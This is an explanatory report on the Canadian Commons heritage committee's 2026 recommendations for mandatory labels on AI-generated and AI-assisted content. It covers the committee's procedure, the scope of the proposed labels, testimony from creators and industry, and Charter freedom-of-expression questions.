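# The Canadian heritage committee's 2026 call for mandatory labels on AI-generated content

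## What is the heritage committee, and what force does its report have?

*Impacts of Artificial Intelligence on the Creative Industries* (2026) is a report by the House of Commons Standing Committee on Canadian Heritage, ten members of Canada's Parliament who oversee federal policy on the arts, broadcasting and the news media. The committee presented it to the House on 14 April 2026, after hearing from writers, musicians, film producers, publishers, researchers and technology companies about how AI was affecting their work. The report makes 13 recommendations to the federal government, none of which has the force of law. In recommendations 3 and 4, the committee asks for labels on content that an AI system has made or helped people to make.

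Karadeglija (2026), writing for The Canadian Press two days later, mentioned the labels in the first sentence and the copyright proposals only near the end. Michael Geist, a University of Ottawa law professor who had testified in the study, instead criticized the "lead recommendation," 1(c), under which companies would need creators' consent before using their works to train AI. That recommendation concerns the material used to train AI, while the labels would apply to what AI produces, so a person can consistently favour one and oppose the other.

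### Generative AI and training

Generative AI means AI systems that produce text, images, audio or video after training on large collections of existing material. The committee distinguished it from "agentic" AI, which carries out tasks on a user's behalf. Witnesses discussed both, but the labels are for content, so they mainly concern generative AI.

A generative model is a very large set of numbers. To train a text model, software has it predict the next word in a fragment of existing writing, compares the prediction with the original, and adjusts the numbers slightly so that the next prediction comes closer. Image models commonly learn by restoring pictures that software has covered in noise. After an enormous number of these steps, the model has learned enough of the patterns in its training material to produce new sentences or pictures.

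Training an AI model requires copies of existing works, and companies get many of them by scraping, or using software to collect material from websites in bulk. University Affairs reported in *Leaders from the creative industries urge Parliament to act* that a music-industry witness told the committee that companies had already scraped nearly every song a Canadian songwriter ever wrote. Outsiders can hardly check this claim because developers seldom publish full lists of their training material. Most of the report's copyright argument stems from this copying.

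### What a standing committee is

The House of Commons has 25 standing committees, according to its guide *Committees*. They are called "standing" because the House renews them automatically at the start of each parliamentary session, whereas it sets up special committees for a single job. Most oversee one or more government departments. They review bills and spending, question ministers and officials, and carry out studies.

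The heritage committee began this study under Standing Order 108(2), one of the House's permanent rules. The rule lets each departmental committee look into what its department is for and how it is run, without anyone's permission, and report its findings to the House. The House's annotated edition of the rules, *Chapter XIII — Committees*, describes this as a blanket reference, meaning that members may take up any matter relating to the department that they think worthwhile.

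The committee deals with the Department of Canadian Heritage, so its members approached AI as a question about culture and the people who earn a living from it. Much of what they recommended falls partly outside that department's responsibilities. The industry minister is formally responsible for the Copyright Act, although the industry and heritage departments share copyright policy, and AI has had its own minister since 2025.

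Parties hold committee seats roughly in proportion to their seats in the House. On the heritage committee that gave five Liberals, four Conservatives and one member of the Bloc Québécois, the party that runs candidates only in Quebec:

| Party | Members named in the report |
|---|---|
| Liberal | Lisa Hepfner (chair), Fares Al Soud, David Myles, Bienvenu-Olivier Ntumba, Zoe Royer |
| Conservative | Rachael Thomas (vice-chair), Kerry Diotte, Bernard Généreux, Kevin Waugh |
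| Bloc Québécois | Martin Champoux (vice-chair) |

The governing Liberals were therefore the largest group on the committee but did not control it. A committee chair votes only to break a tie, which left four Liberal votes against five from the opposition. Champoux's vote thus decided the matter whenever the two larger parties disagreed. For example, according to the committee's *Minutes of Proceedings* (2025) for 22 September, Myles moved to shorten a minister's appearance from two hours to one in a separate study of the media. The four Liberals voted for the change, but it failed because Champoux and the four Conservatives voted against it.

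### Why the recommendations bind nobody

A committee can call witnesses, send for documents and report its views, but it cannot make law, spend public money or give orders to ministers. Presenting a report only puts its findings before the House and the public.

The House can go further and vote to "concur" in a report, which makes the committee's view the view of the House. But in a ruling collected in *Selected Decisions of Speaker Geoff Regan 2015 - 2019*, Regan held that House resolutions are "expressions of opinion" whatever their wording, and do not require the government to act. He drew on a 2005 case in which a member accused the prime minister of contempt of Parliament for disregarding a committee report in which the House had concurred. For labels to become compulsory, Parliament would have to pass a bill, or a minister or regulator would have to make a rule under an existing Act.

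### The right to an answer

A committee can demand a reply from the government. Under Standing Order 109, it may ask the government to table a comprehensive response (place it formally before the House) within 120 days. The heritage committee made that request, which is noted in the House's official record, *Journals No. 102* (2026). The 120 days began on Tuesday 14 April 2026, when Hepfner presented the report.

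The response period runs in calendar days and begins the day after presentation, according to the Government of Canada's *Guidelines for Preparing Government Responses to Parliamentary Committee Reports* (2023). The last day was so 12 August 2026, during the House's usual summer break. Ministers can still meet a summer deadline by sending the response to the Clerk of the House.

The committee's request for a response also delayed any vote of the whole House on its proposed labels. No member may move that the House concur in the report until the government responds or the 120 days run out in mid-August.

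The rule calls for a "comprehensive" response, but the guidelines let ministers answer each recommendation in turn, group them by theme, or send the committee chair a general letter setting out the government's position. Speakers have consistently refused to judge whether a response is comprehensive enough.

The Privy Council Office, the department that supports the prime minister and Cabinet, names a lead minister for the government's response. Officials in that minister's department draft it and consult other departments, and Cabinet must approve the text before anyone outside government may see it. The Cabinet paper containing the draft does not normally seek authority for new policies or programs. The government can use a response to tell Parliament its position, but ministers rarely use the process to decide on new action.

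A late response breaks the rules but carries no automatic penalty. In 1986 an opposition member complained that the government had not answered a committee report presented 140 days earlier. Speaker John Bosley agreed that the government had broken the rule, but he found no remedy in the Standing Orders and said his ruling would bring the breach to the minister's attention (*Selected Decisions of Speaker John Bosley 1984 - 1986*). The minister tabled a response immediately afterwards. The current guidelines for departments include a warning that lateness could lead to a charge of contempt of Parliament.

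According to the guidelines, a request for a government response survives prorogation, which closes one session of a Parliament, but lapses on dissolution, which ends the Parliament before a general election. On the day it planned the AI study, the heritage committee also readopted three reports from the previous Parliament that the government had never answered. They covered technology companies' resistance to regulation, illegal sexually explicit material online and a national media forum. The members blamed the prorogation of January 2025 for the missing responses, but according to the guidelines the requests lapsed with the dissolution that March. The committee requested all three responses again.

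### How the study ran

A subcommittee proposed giving the study priority on 17 September 2025, and the full committee agreed on 22 September. Members had two days to submit their witness lists. The committee planned at least five meetings and held seven, from 6 October to 5 November 2025. It heard 43 witnesses and received eight written briefs. The report's appendix names only 41 of the witnesses. The other two are evidently Jonathan Roberge and Étienne Grenier, of a Quebec research chair on AI and French-language digital technology. The House of Commons minutes list both as witnesses on 27 October, and the report quotes them.

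Committee members choose their witnesses, so the balance of testimony partly reflects whom they invited. Just over half of the 43 witnesses came from artists' unions, writers' and directors' guilds, copyright collectives (which license works and collect payments for rights holders), or associations of publishers, music companies, producers and other cultural bodies. Fewer came from the technology side. Two were from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram and was the only large developer of generative models to appear. Others came from a video-game start-up, an AI research institute in Alberta and a few smaller firms. The committee's statement that "the bulk of the testimony" expressed profound concern is therefore good evidence of what organized creators in Canada think, but much weaker evidence of opinion in general. Even so, the committee estimated that about half of its witnesses saw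 some benefit in AI tools for creativity or efficiency.

Drafting took longer than the hearings. The committee tabled the minutes of four further meetings along with the report, and it adopted the text at the last of them, on 24 March 2026, according to the calendar in openparliament.ca's *Canadian Heritage Committee in 2026* (2026). Committees usually go through draft reports in private. The minutes of the final meeting, which the House published as *CHPC Committee Meeting*, record that members agreed to the draft "as amended". They list no recorded vote and do not show who asked for which change.

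The Conservatives then attached a supplementary opinion. House rules allow members to add such opinions after the chair's signature, but they do not count as part of the report. The Conservatives warned against overregulation and urged the government to address harmful uses of AI rather than the technology itself. They called the opinion supplementary, not dissenting, and the main report already contained a similar recommendation.

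### The law when the study began

The previous government had tried to pass a general AI law. In June 2022 it introduced Bill C-27, which combined a rewrite of private-sector privacy law with a proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. The AI part would have placed duties on those who build or operate "high-impact" systems, and left much of the detail to later regulations. Parliament was prorogued on 6 January 2025, according to the House's *Status of House Business* (2025), while the bill was still in committee in the House. Unpassed government bills die at prorogation unless the House later votes to revive them, and it did not revive C-27.

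Canada therefore had no general federal statute on AI when the heritage committee began its study eight months later, and no general requirement to tell the public when AI had made a text, picture, song or video. Existing laws still applied to AI, most importantly the Copyright Act, and witnesses from the creative industries mostly wanted Parliament to uphold that Act as it stood. There was no comparable law on labels, so the committee was asking for something new.

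### The 13 recommendations

Recommendation 1 deals with copyright. It covers how the Copyright Act applies to AI-generated content, disclosure of training data, and the consent rule in 1(c). Recommendation 2 calls for Canadian-controlled data infrastructure and AI tools, and recommendation 7 for continued support of the national AI research institutes. Recommendation 3 covers labels for fully AI-generated (“fully synthetic”) content, and recommendation 4 covers content that people make with AI's help. Recommendations 5, 6 and 11 concern the Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence. The committee wants a working group on culture, at least two new members from the cultural community, and an inquiry into how much human work an AI-assisted creation should need to qualify for copyright. In recommendation 8, the committee asks the government to regulate AI's harmful outcomes rather than the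 technology. The remaining recommendations call for a national AI literacy strategy (9), cultural funding that supports human jobs (10), collections of cultural data under ethical governance (12), and funding for creators from underrepresented communities (13).

Some of these recommendations would be much easier to carry out than others. The Department of Canadian Heritage could rewrite its funding guidelines on its own authority, and the government could appoint new members to an advisory council within weeks. Recommendation 3, which would require digital platforms, broadcasters, public institutions and cultural organizations to label AI-generated content, would almost certainly need legislation.

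## What would have to be labelled, and by whom?

The committee asked the government to "require" labels on fully AI-generated content (recommendation 3), but for AI-assisted content it asked for a framework under which labelling could be compulsory, voluntary or a mixture (recommendation 4). The headline on Karadeglija's news report, "AI content should be labelled", covered both recommendations.

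Both texts leave large gaps. Depending on how the government filled them, the labels could cover a fairly narrow class of synthetic songs and videos, or almost every photograph Canadians take with a phone.

### The rule for fully AI-generated content

Recommendation 3 in the Standing Committee on Canadian Heritage's *List of Recommendations* applies to "all fully synthetic or AI-generated content", which can be read in two ways. If "fully" modifies both adjectives, the rule covers only content that AI made entirely. If it modifies only "synthetic", the rule also covers anything "AI-generated", however small AI's part, and could include a human-made film with one generated shot. The French version, the Comité permanent du patrimoine canadien's *Impacts de l'intelligence artificielle sur les industries créatives* (2026), has the same ambiguity. The narrower reading is better because the committee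 dealt with assisted content separately in recommendation 4, so under the broader reading the same film could need two labels.

The labels would have to be standardized, visible and understandable to the public. Platforms could not each invent their own badge, so somebody would have to prescribe a common one. The committee suggested no wording or symbol. A hidden signal that only software can read would not count as visible, and a notice buried in a website's terms of service probably would not either. The visibility requirement is hard to apply to audio, since a radio listener would need a spoken notice. But the committee is very unlikely to have meant to leave out audio, because it named broadcasters in the rule and heard a great deal about synthetic music.

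The House of Commons Standing Committee on Canadian Heritage did not define "content" or say whether text counts. Text probably does, because a footnote in the committee's report quotes a definition of generative AI that lists text, images, video, audio and software code as kinds of content. The committee also heard from the Association of Canadian Publishers about dubious biographies of Prime Minister Mark Carney crowding Amazon's search results. But if all text counts, a chatbot's answer to a request for a recipe would need a label, even though the person who asked already knows where it came from. A sensible law would exempt such cases, but the committee proposed no exemptions.

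The committee said it wanted to promote transparency, maintain trust and protect Canada's "information and cultural ecosystem". These aims do little to narrow the rule. The mention of information suggests that the rule would extend well beyond the creative industries the committee had studied, to news and official communications.

### The framework for AI-assisted content

Recommendation 4 concerns content "created with the assistance of artificial intelligence". The French version appears broader because it refers to *tout contenu* ("all content"). Both versions call for "systematic" labelling, which sounds like a general duty. Yet one of the framework's purposes is to "enable" (in French, *outiller*, "to equip") artists and institutions to disclose their use of AI, which sounds more like a common vocabulary for those who choose to disclose. A government could defend either a mandatory or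 a voluntary scheme as faithful to this text.

The committee named metadata (information attached to a file), digital watermarks (signals hidden in the content) "or other robust technical solutions" as methods. A person looking at a picture sees neither metadata nor a hidden watermark, so for the labelling to be "easily identifiable", as the committee wanted, an app or website would have to read the metadata or watermark and display a notice. The committee did not say who must build that feature. It also did not repeat the word "visible" from recommendation 3, so a notice that appears only when a viewer opens a details panel might be enough for assisted content.

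The framework should also distinguish content that AI generated entirely from content "co-created by humans". But assistance is a much broader idea than co-creation. A spelling checker assists a novelist without being a co-author. The committee provided no category for work that AI only assisted, so a lightly corrected novel would either carry the same label as a song half-generated by AI or fall outside the framework, despite the French *tout* ("all").

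### Who would carry the duty

The committee introduced its list of platforms, broadcasters, public institutions and cultural organizations with the word "including", so the government could add others. Newspapers, advertisers and political parties are not on it, although a newspaper's website might count as a digital platform. The French word for broadcasters, *diffuseurs*, can also mean distributors, which could include booksellers and cinemas.

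AI developers are also missing from the list, even though the committee named them in recommendation 1(b), on disclosure of training data. They may count as "technical intermediaries", whose responsibilities the government would define in guidelines along with those of producers and broadcasters. Whether they are covered matters in practice because a developer can mark a picture when its model produces it, whereas a platform that receives the picture later has to rely on that mark, the uploader's honesty or detection software.

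Leaving guidelines to settle who does what is an odd choice, because guidelines normally explain a legal duty. A court could hardly fine a broadcaster for neglecting a task that only a guideline had assigned. To make the rule enforceable, the government would probably have to put the main responsibilities into the law or regulations.

Recommendation 3 also leaves unclear whether private individuals would have to label content. Someone who posts a generated picture on Facebook is not a platform or a cultural organization, but might be a "producer". The most natural reading is that Facebook would have to label the picture, and it could then make users declare AI content when they upload it. If the same person emailed the picture to a cousin, probably nobody would have to label it. In the Standing Committee on Canadian Heritage's *Evidence* (2025) for 3 November, Warren Sonoda, president of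 the Directors Guild of Canada, described a harder case, in which a viewer asks a platform for an episode of the comedy *Trailer Park Boys* starring the viewer's friend and dog, and the platform generates it on the spot. Read literally, recommendation 3 would still require a label, even though the only viewer already knows the episode is AI-generated.

The committee also left out how anyone would enforce the rule:

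- **Detection.** A platform might have to label only what uploaders declare, or it might have to search for AI content that they have concealed. Searching would cost far more and would produce mistakes.
- **Penalties and appeals.** The committee proposed no fines, and no remedy for a musician whose own recording a platform wrongly labels as synthetic.
- **Regulator.** Broadcasters already answer to the Canadian Radio-television and Telecommunications Commission. The committee did not say whether that body, another one or several together should supervise the labels.
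- **Reach.** The rule might or might not cover content made abroad, or before the rule began. Foreign companies own most of the technology that distributes culture in Canada, as the committee itself noted, so this is not a minor detail.

Recommendation 8, on regulating harmful outcomes rather than the technology, could justify exemptions, since a duty to label all fully AI-generated content would cover plenty of harmless material. A minister could reconcile that duty with recommendation 8 by treating the concealment of AI use as the harm, because it damages public trust or takes income from artists. A minister who took recommendation 8 more strictly could require labels only on content likely to mislead.

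### Where assistance ends and generation begins

During the hearings, David Myles, a Liberal member of the committee and a former professional musician, distinguished between using AI as a tool and letting it become "the creative force itself". Most people would agree with him about the extremes, but lawmakers would also have to decide how to treat the cases in between, which include a great deal of current work.

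Marc-Olivier Ducharme spoke for ArtIA, a group of cultural organizations, research centres and artists. According to the Standing Committee on Canadian Heritage's *Evidence* (2025) for 8 October, he told members that most artists he works with use AI every day, "whether they want it or not", because it is built into Adobe Photoshop and phone cameras. Some also use it to track dancers' bodies on stage. Eric Chan, a digital artist, writes code that produces images and uses AI to make the code run faster, but he makes the artistic decisions himself. All of these uses are "assistance" in the ordinary sense. If the framework covered them all, the label would appear on so much content that it would tell people very little.

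Lawmakers could base the rule on what share of the finished work came from a model. That is simple to state, but a synthetic lead vocal may be a small part of a recording and still be the main thing people listen to. They could instead ask who made the creative choices, which is close to Myles's distinction, but then they would have to decide how much creative credit a prompt deserves. One person might publish the result of a single-sentence prompt while another spends a week revising instructions and rejects 200 versions, yet the model produced every pixel in both cases. Lawmakers could also require a label when people would feel misled if they learned what AI had done. This would cover a cloned voice and leave out colour correction, but it would depend on guesses about what audiences care about.

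None of these tests can be applied without first deciding what counts as one piece of content. An AI-generated illustration in a human-written book is fully AI-generated if the illustration is judged on its own, but counts as a small amount of AI assistance if the book is judged as a whole. The committee did not address this question, which affects the outcome in several of the cases below.

Two identical image files can come from very different processes, and a platform receives only the files. Platforms would therefore depend heavily on creators' reports about their own work to distinguish generated content from assisted content.

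### Six cases

The examples in the table come from the testimony or closely follow it. The labels are the most plausible reading of the committee's text.

| Case | What AI did | Label the text seems to require |
|---|---|---|
| Song by an invented band | Apparently made the music | Visible label for fully AI-generated content |
| New song by a singer who lost his voice after a stroke | Helped to recreate the voice | AI-assisted |
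| Translated song in the original singer's voice | Produced a new lead vocal | AI-assisted, at least if the whole song is the unit |
| Film with a de-aged actor | Altered the actor's appearance | AI-assisted |
| Game with AI-drawn background textures | Drew minor scenery | AI-assisted if the images stay in the game |
| Reporter's story with an AI summary | Condensed the story | Fully AI-generated, for the summary only |

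Dave Anctil, who researches the social effects of AI, told the committee that music by The Velvet Sundown, the invented band, had millions of plays on Spotify. If a model composed and performed the songs, Spotify would be the obvious body to display the label. If a person wrote the lyrics and a model set them to music, the songs would arguably be co-created, and the milder framework of recommendation 4 would apply. A made-up identity would not itself require a label, so human musicians could record under one without labelling their songs. An AI-generated photograph of the band would need its own label.

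Randy Travis, an American country singer, lost his voice after a stroke in 2013. Patrick Rogers, who heads the major record labels' association, Music Canada, said Travis and Warner Music Nashville later used AI to help record the song *Where That Came From*. People worked on every note, which makes the song a clear example of assisted content. The committee proposed no exception for artists who use AI because of an illness or disability. A bare "made with AI" notice would be accurate, but it could lead listeners to underrate Travis's part in the song. A note saying AI had restored the singer's own voice would be fairer, but that much detail is hard to fit into a standard label.

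Rogers's other example was a Spanish version of Brenda Lee's *Rockin' Around the Christmas Tree*. Universal Music Group kept the original music and backing vocals and replaced Lee's lead vocal with a Spanish one, using a model derived from her voice. Lee approved the result. The recording as a whole is mostly human work, but a strict regulator could ask for a notice about the lead vocal, which might well be fully AI-generated when considered separately.

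Lee's consent doesn't affect the label, because the committee's text depends only on how the content was made. A forger who laid a cloned voice over human-played music would have to use the same label as Universal. Tania Kontoyanni of the Union des artistes, a performers' union, told the committee that artists had found albums released under their names that they hadn't made. Buyers who saw a correct AI label on such an album would learn that it was made with AI, but not that it was fraudulent.

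The example of the de-aged actor comes from a brief by the Motion Picture Association–Canada, which represents film studios. The brief listed de-aging alongside colour correction and sharpening blurred images as work that AI can do. A real person still performs the role, so the film is AI-assisted, and a line in the credits might be enough to disclose it. But the broad French wording would also cover colour correction, and the association argued against labels for such low-risk visual effects. If the studio instead used make-up to make the actor look younger, it would not have to disclose anything, even if audiences could not tell the difference.

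Whether a game would need a label depends on how its artists use AI. Paul Fogolin, who heads the Entertainment Software Association of Canada, described two uses in his testimony. He first said that artists could use generative AI for "quick visual references" for background textures. The artist would look at the generated picture and then draw the texture by hand, so nothing the model made would be in the finished game. He later described AI helping to create basic textures, bushes and trees, which players presumably would see. Under the committee's text, the second use calls for an AI-assisted label. The first might too, because the AI did assist, but a requirement to label every reference image would be nearly impossible to enforce.

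Some games would also be hard to label. Alexandra Kearney's company, Artificial Agency, builds systems that adapt a game's content while someone is playing. There is no finished file to inspect, so a publisher would have to label the game in advance for content AI might later produce.

The news example is adapted from the testimony, which dealt mostly with search engines' AI summaries and newsrooms' own uses of AI. Suppose a reporter writes a story and the newspaper's AI software adds a three-sentence summary. The model chose all the words of the summary, so the sensible result is a visible label on the summary and none on the story. If an editor rewrote the summary, it would become AI-assisted. A Google summary of the same story would also need the visible label, and Google would be both its producer and the platform showing it.

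It is less clear whether using AI to research a story would require a label. Vicky Mochama of Press Forward, which represents independent news outlets, described a newsroom using AI to identify the main issues in a municipal election and shape a 30-question survey of candidates. Readers never see the AI's output directly, but it influenced what they read. Under a literal reading of "assistance", the outlet should disclose that it used AI.

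### Why copyright needs a different line

In recommendation 11, the committee asked the Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence, which advises the federal government, to determine how much "human intervention" an AI-assisted work needs to qualify for copyright. The Directors Guild had suggested that the heritage department commission a study of this question. The committee did not ask anyone to determine the equivalent threshold for labels.

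Recommendation 1(a) is ambiguous. In it, the committee asked the government to ensure that the Copyright Act applies to AI-generated content "in order to guarantee copyright protection". That could mean granting copyright to the AI content itself, in which case a threshold of human involvement would have little purpose, or protecting human works against AI output that copies them. The second meaning fits the rest of the report better, since creators' groups largely opposed copyright for purely machine-made works, and the French version lacks the phrase about guaranteeing protection.

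A single test for copyright and labels would give creators only one rule to learn, but the two systems have different purposes. Under that test, work with enough human input for copyright would count as AI-assisted, and anything with less would count as fully AI-generated. Neal McDougall of the Writers Guild of Canada told the committee that copyright exists to encourage creation and reward people for their labour. Labels are meant to inform audiences about how a work was made. Audiences may still want to know how AI was used in the Brenda Lee recording and the film with the de-aged actor, even though both contain ample human authorship.

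The line for copyright and the line for labelling can also fall in different places within a single work. Sonoda said that a person who selects and arranges AI-generated elements might earn copyright through that arrangement. If an editor chose and ordered 40 generated images for a picture book, the editor might own rights in the sequence, while each image would still be fully AI-generated and need a visible label under recommendation 3. Conversely, a songwriter might contribute a few lines to a machine-made song, too little for copyright in the whole but enough that the song was not strictly "fully AI-generated".

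Timing is a practical reason to keep the tests separate. Courts usually examine authorship only when there is a dispute over a work, and they can hear evidence about how it was made. But someone has to choose a label for every item before publication, often without legal advice, so a labelling rule has to be cruder than a copyright rule.

McDougall also warned of "copyright laundering", in which a company adds a person to a machine-made work just to obtain legal protection. He wanted a high threshold for that reason. Companies could do something similar with labels if a small human edit were enough to change "fully AI-generated" to "AI-assisted". If copyright and labelling used the same threshold, a company that met it would gain both the exclusive rights and the more flattering label.

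## Why did the committee want labels, and who disagreed?

The House of Commons Standing Committee on Canadian Heritage gave little explanation for its labelling proposals. Its discussion of copyright and training data fills about nine pages, but the passage on labels, headed "Transparency for Outputs", is only about 130 words. It cites three supporters of labelling and one critic, and a footnote cites ten more witnesses on the supporters' side. The footnote omits Erin Finlay of Access Copyright, a collective that licenses published works, who also said platforms should disclose which outputs are AI-generated.

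At least 13 of the 43 witnesses wanted AI content identified, though their reasons differed. Several gave the idea only a sentence or two in statements that were mainly about copyright.

### Informed choice

Dave Anctil made the fullest case for labels on 6 October 2025, the first day of the hearings. He told the Standing Committee on Canadian Heritage that the law protects professions such as medicine and engineering, and that a doctor who consults ChatGPT is still responsible for the diagnosis. Artists have no such protection. Anyone can generate an album and sell it, and the market determines who counts as an artist. Anctil complained that the public often makes that choice without knowing what it is hearing or watching. He cited The Velvet Sundown and Tilly Norwood, a synthetic "actress" created by a studio called Particle6. He said labels would let people "make an informed judgment"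 and offer some protection against misinformation.

He expected people to learn from a label that synthetic productions "are not works of art", which is an opinion about their value. The committee asked only for a label to disclose how the content was made. How something was made can also be disputed. Anctil described The Velvet Sundown as one person's simulation, while the project's Spotify page had by then claimed "human creative direction".

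Anctil's objection was also partly about training data, which a label would not reveal. Bernard Généreux, a Conservative member, asked whether David Myles would still be an artist if he used AI to make music. Anctil said yes, as long as Myles used his own data. He said he would call it theft if someone else made an album with a model trained partly on Myles's songs, hid behind a pseudonym and claimed copyright. Both works could carry the same label. No member asked Anctil about his labelling proposal for the rest of the meeting.

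In *Appearance on the Impacts of Technological Advances in Artificial Intelligence*, Marie-Julie Desrochers (2025) asked for a legal duty to identify "exclusively AI-generated content". She heads the Coalition for the Diversity of Cultural Expressions, whose 50 member organizations represent more than 350,000 creators. She confirmed to Myles that the coalition meant only works made entirely with AI, and that artists should remain free to use AI as a tool. Recommendation 3 matches her request, but Recommendation 4 also covers AI-assisted content, which is more than the largest creators' coalition at the hearings had asked for.

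Travis Croken of the Canadian Authors Association came closer to recommendation 4. He asked how readers could tell which parts of a novel the author wrote and which came from AI, and said the uncertainty undermined their confidence in the author. A publisher would have to mark individual passages to answer his question fully. A single "AI-assisted" notice on the cover might make readers more suspicious of the whole book.

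John Illingworth of the Association of Canadian Publishers gave the clearest example of a buyer losing money. On 22 October he told the Standing Committee on Canadian Heritage that searching Amazon.ca for "Mark Carney biography" returned a "slew" of supposed biographies. Some ranked above *Value(s)*, which Carney wrote himself, and some were selling. Illingworth said the average customer could not tell a properly researched book from "incoherent slop" before paying for it.

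In his opening statement, Illingworth gave no count of the books or their sales. He said that many had AI-generated covers, but not how he knew that AI had written the text. Even so, a label could plausibly reduce the problem he described, because buyers need the information when they are deciding whether to buy, and the seller controls the page they are looking at. It would not protect them from worthless biographies written by people. Illingworth wanted to make "AI platforms" responsible for labelling, but Amazon is better placed to warn its customers. In 2023 it began requiring people who self-publish through its Kindle service to declare AI-generated text and images, but it did not show buyers those declarations.

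The Screen Composers Guild of Canada relied on public opinion. The committee quoted its claim that consumers "prefer works created by real humans", but gave no number. The guild's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Canadian Screen Composers* (2025), a submission to a separate federal consultation, makes the same claim and reports that 90% of consumers think it important to know that a real person created the media they consume. The guild took this figure from an article in the trade publication Digital Music News, and gave no sample size or question wording. The figure is weak evidence of what people would buy, since respondents can agree with such a statement without changing what they buy. It is better evidence that people want to be told whether a person made a work, but a voluntary "made by humans" mark might satisfy many of them too.

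In the same submission, the guild asked for a much more demanding measure, a duty to track and disclose which copyrighted works an AI system had drawn on to generate a new one. Alexandra Kearney, the game developer, told the committee that a model does not make "a straight copy" from training data to output, and that tracing influences would require very different models. The committee did not recommend output tracing.

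### How much AI music is there?

Véronique Guèvremont, a law professor at Laval University, supplied the two main figures behind the claim that synthetic content is flooding the market. One was her statement to the Standing Committee on Canadian Heritage on 29 October that AI generates more than 10% of the tracks published each day on some music platforms. She did not name the platforms or give a source.

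Her figure resembles one from January 2025, when the French streaming service Deezer reported that its software was detecting about 10,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, roughly 10% of new uploads. Deezer reported 28% in September and 34%, or about 50,000 tracks a day, in November. The 10% figure was much too low for Deezer by the time Guèvremont testified, and the committee repeated it in April 2026 without an update. Deezer's counts cover one service and depend on its own software, so they do not establish the share on other services. Arun Chaturvedi, president of the Songwriters' Association of Canada, said in an interview published by the Saskatchewan news site paNOW that people were already uploading 100,000 songs a day to Spotify before AI songs added to the total. He gave no figure for AI's share.

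Upload counts are also a poor measure of listening. Deezer reported in 2025 that fully AI-generated tracks accounted for only about 0.5% of streams, and that up to 70% of those streams were fraudulent. Patrick Rogers of Music Canada complained about people who upload music only to generate artificial plays and collect money from the pool that pays artists. A visible label would not stop this, because the supposed listener is a computer program. Labels could still help human listeners avoid synthetic songs, but by Deezer's figures those songs took up very little of their listening time.

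Guèvremont's second figure was a forecast that creators could lose nearly a quarter of their revenue by 2028. It comes from a 2024 study by the consulting firm PMP Strategy for CISAC, the international confederation of societies that collect royalties for creators. The forecast loss was 24% for music creators and 21% for people who work in film and television. The committee gave 24% for "creators" in general, although the Screen Composers Guild of Canada had correctly described it as a figure for music.

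The consultants modelled how far AI output might replace human work if the rules stayed as they were. They projected revenue at risk rather than measuring losses, and the result depends heavily on their assumptions about substitution. CISAC also has a financial interest in the result, since its members, including the Canadian society SOCAN, would collect much of the money if AI companies had to pay for licences. The forecast may still be right, but it is poor support for labels in particular. A label would recover lost income only if enough people who saw it chose human work instead, and experiments are needed to test whether they would.

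Guèvremont called identifying AI content "a step in the right direction", but she mainly wanted to limit competition between synthetic and human work. She suggested that artificially created content should not qualify as "CanCon", the official status that lets programs and songs count toward Canadian broadcasting quotas. To apply that rule, a regulator would need reliable information about how a song was made, but the public would not necessarily have to see it.

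### Geist's support for identification

Michael Geist gave a narrower reason for labels at the same meeting. He said AI was already part of ordinary creative work and that restricting its use could do harm. But he saw a risk of confusion from "AI slop" in video and from badly made AI news. He said such content "should be properly identified" and that labelling it would make original human work more valuable.

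The committee quoted that remark but left out how he proposed to act on it. Geist wanted to work with the news, video, music and AI industries on transparency measures suited to each, and did not ask for one compulsory label across the economy. But his next sentence was about distinguishing human-generated from AI-generated content in general, so his support was not strictly limited to labelling material that misleads. He belongs among the supporters of recommendation 3's aim, with doubts about its breadth.

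Later in the meeting, a member asked who would decide whether AI-generated news was objective. Geist said no government agency should, because people would abandon services that proved unreliable. Labels could help them do so, since readers can hardly blame a service for bad AI reporting if they think a journalist wrote it.

The argument that AI content should be labelled because it is poor may not hold for long. Wyatt Tessari-L'Allié of AI Governance and Safety Canada, who also supported identifying AI content, predicted that within a few years today's low-grade output would be replaced by AI work that made human work look "quaint and simplistic". If he is right, a label that people read as a warning about quality would mislead them, and labelling would have to be justified by the public's interest in who or what made a work, however good it was.

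### The freedom-of-expression objection

In the committee's short passage on labels, only the Motion Picture Association–Canada criticized them. It wanted a "context-specific approach" and warned that compulsory labels on low-risk work such as visual effects could conflict with freedom of expression and spoil the viewing experience. The committee did not answer the freedom-of-expression argument, but it should have, because opponents of a labelling law would probably raise it in court.

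Section 2(b) of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms protects freedom of expression, and the Supreme Court of Canada has read it to include a right not to speak. In *Slaight Communications v. Davidson* (1989), an adjudicator had ordered a radio company to give a dismissed salesman a reference letter stating particular facts about his sales record. The Court upheld the order but treated it as a limit on the company's freedom of expression, even though the facts were established.

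It could do so because section 1 of the Charter permits reasonable limits on rights. The government must show that its aim is important, that the law helps achieve it, and that the law restricts expression no more than reasonably necessary. It must also show that the law's benefits are in proportion to the harm to freedom of expression.

The Court applied this test to tobacco warnings twice. In *RJR-MacDonald v. Canada* (1995), a narrow majority struck down a rule that made manufacturers print health warnings without naming the government as their author. The same law barred the companies from putting almost any other information on the packet. The majority accepted that warnings could be justified, but found that the government had not shown why they had to be unattributed. Parliament then passed a new law, and in *Canada v. JTI-Macdonald* (2007) the Court unanimously upheld attributed warnings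 covering half of the main panels of a cigarette packet.

A compulsory AI label would almost certainly count as a limit on expression, so the association was right to raise the Charter. But the companies in the 2007 case lost, and they had to carry large warnings intended to put customers off their products. A short, accurate notice on a synthetic song would burden a company much less. If the label left the song unchanged and let the distributor add an explanation, it would have a good chance of surviving a Charter challenge.

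The tobacco cases only partly support the government. In those cases it had strong evidence that smoking kills, but the harm from an unlabelled AI-generated song is smaller and harder to measure. Courts also tend to protect artistic and political expression more strongly than product packaging. A notice on screen throughout a satirical film would be harder to defend than a line in its credits.

The objection is strongest for visual effects, the association's own example. If a studio had to disclose AI colour correction but not the same correction done by hand, the government would struggle to explain what the audience gained. Exemptions for minor edits would make the law safer from a Charter challenge. Accurate methods of deciding what needs a label would also help, because a rule that forced a musician to describe her own recording as synthetic would compel a false statement. The Charter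 is another reason not to leave the main duties to guidelines, since section 1 protects only limits "prescribed by law".

### The Conservative opinion

The four Conservative members did not take up the studios' argument. In their supplementary opinion, which does not discuss labels, they describe Canada as already succeeding in AI and overregulation as a threat to that success. They quote Geist on the danger of making Canada uncompetitive but omit his call for identification.

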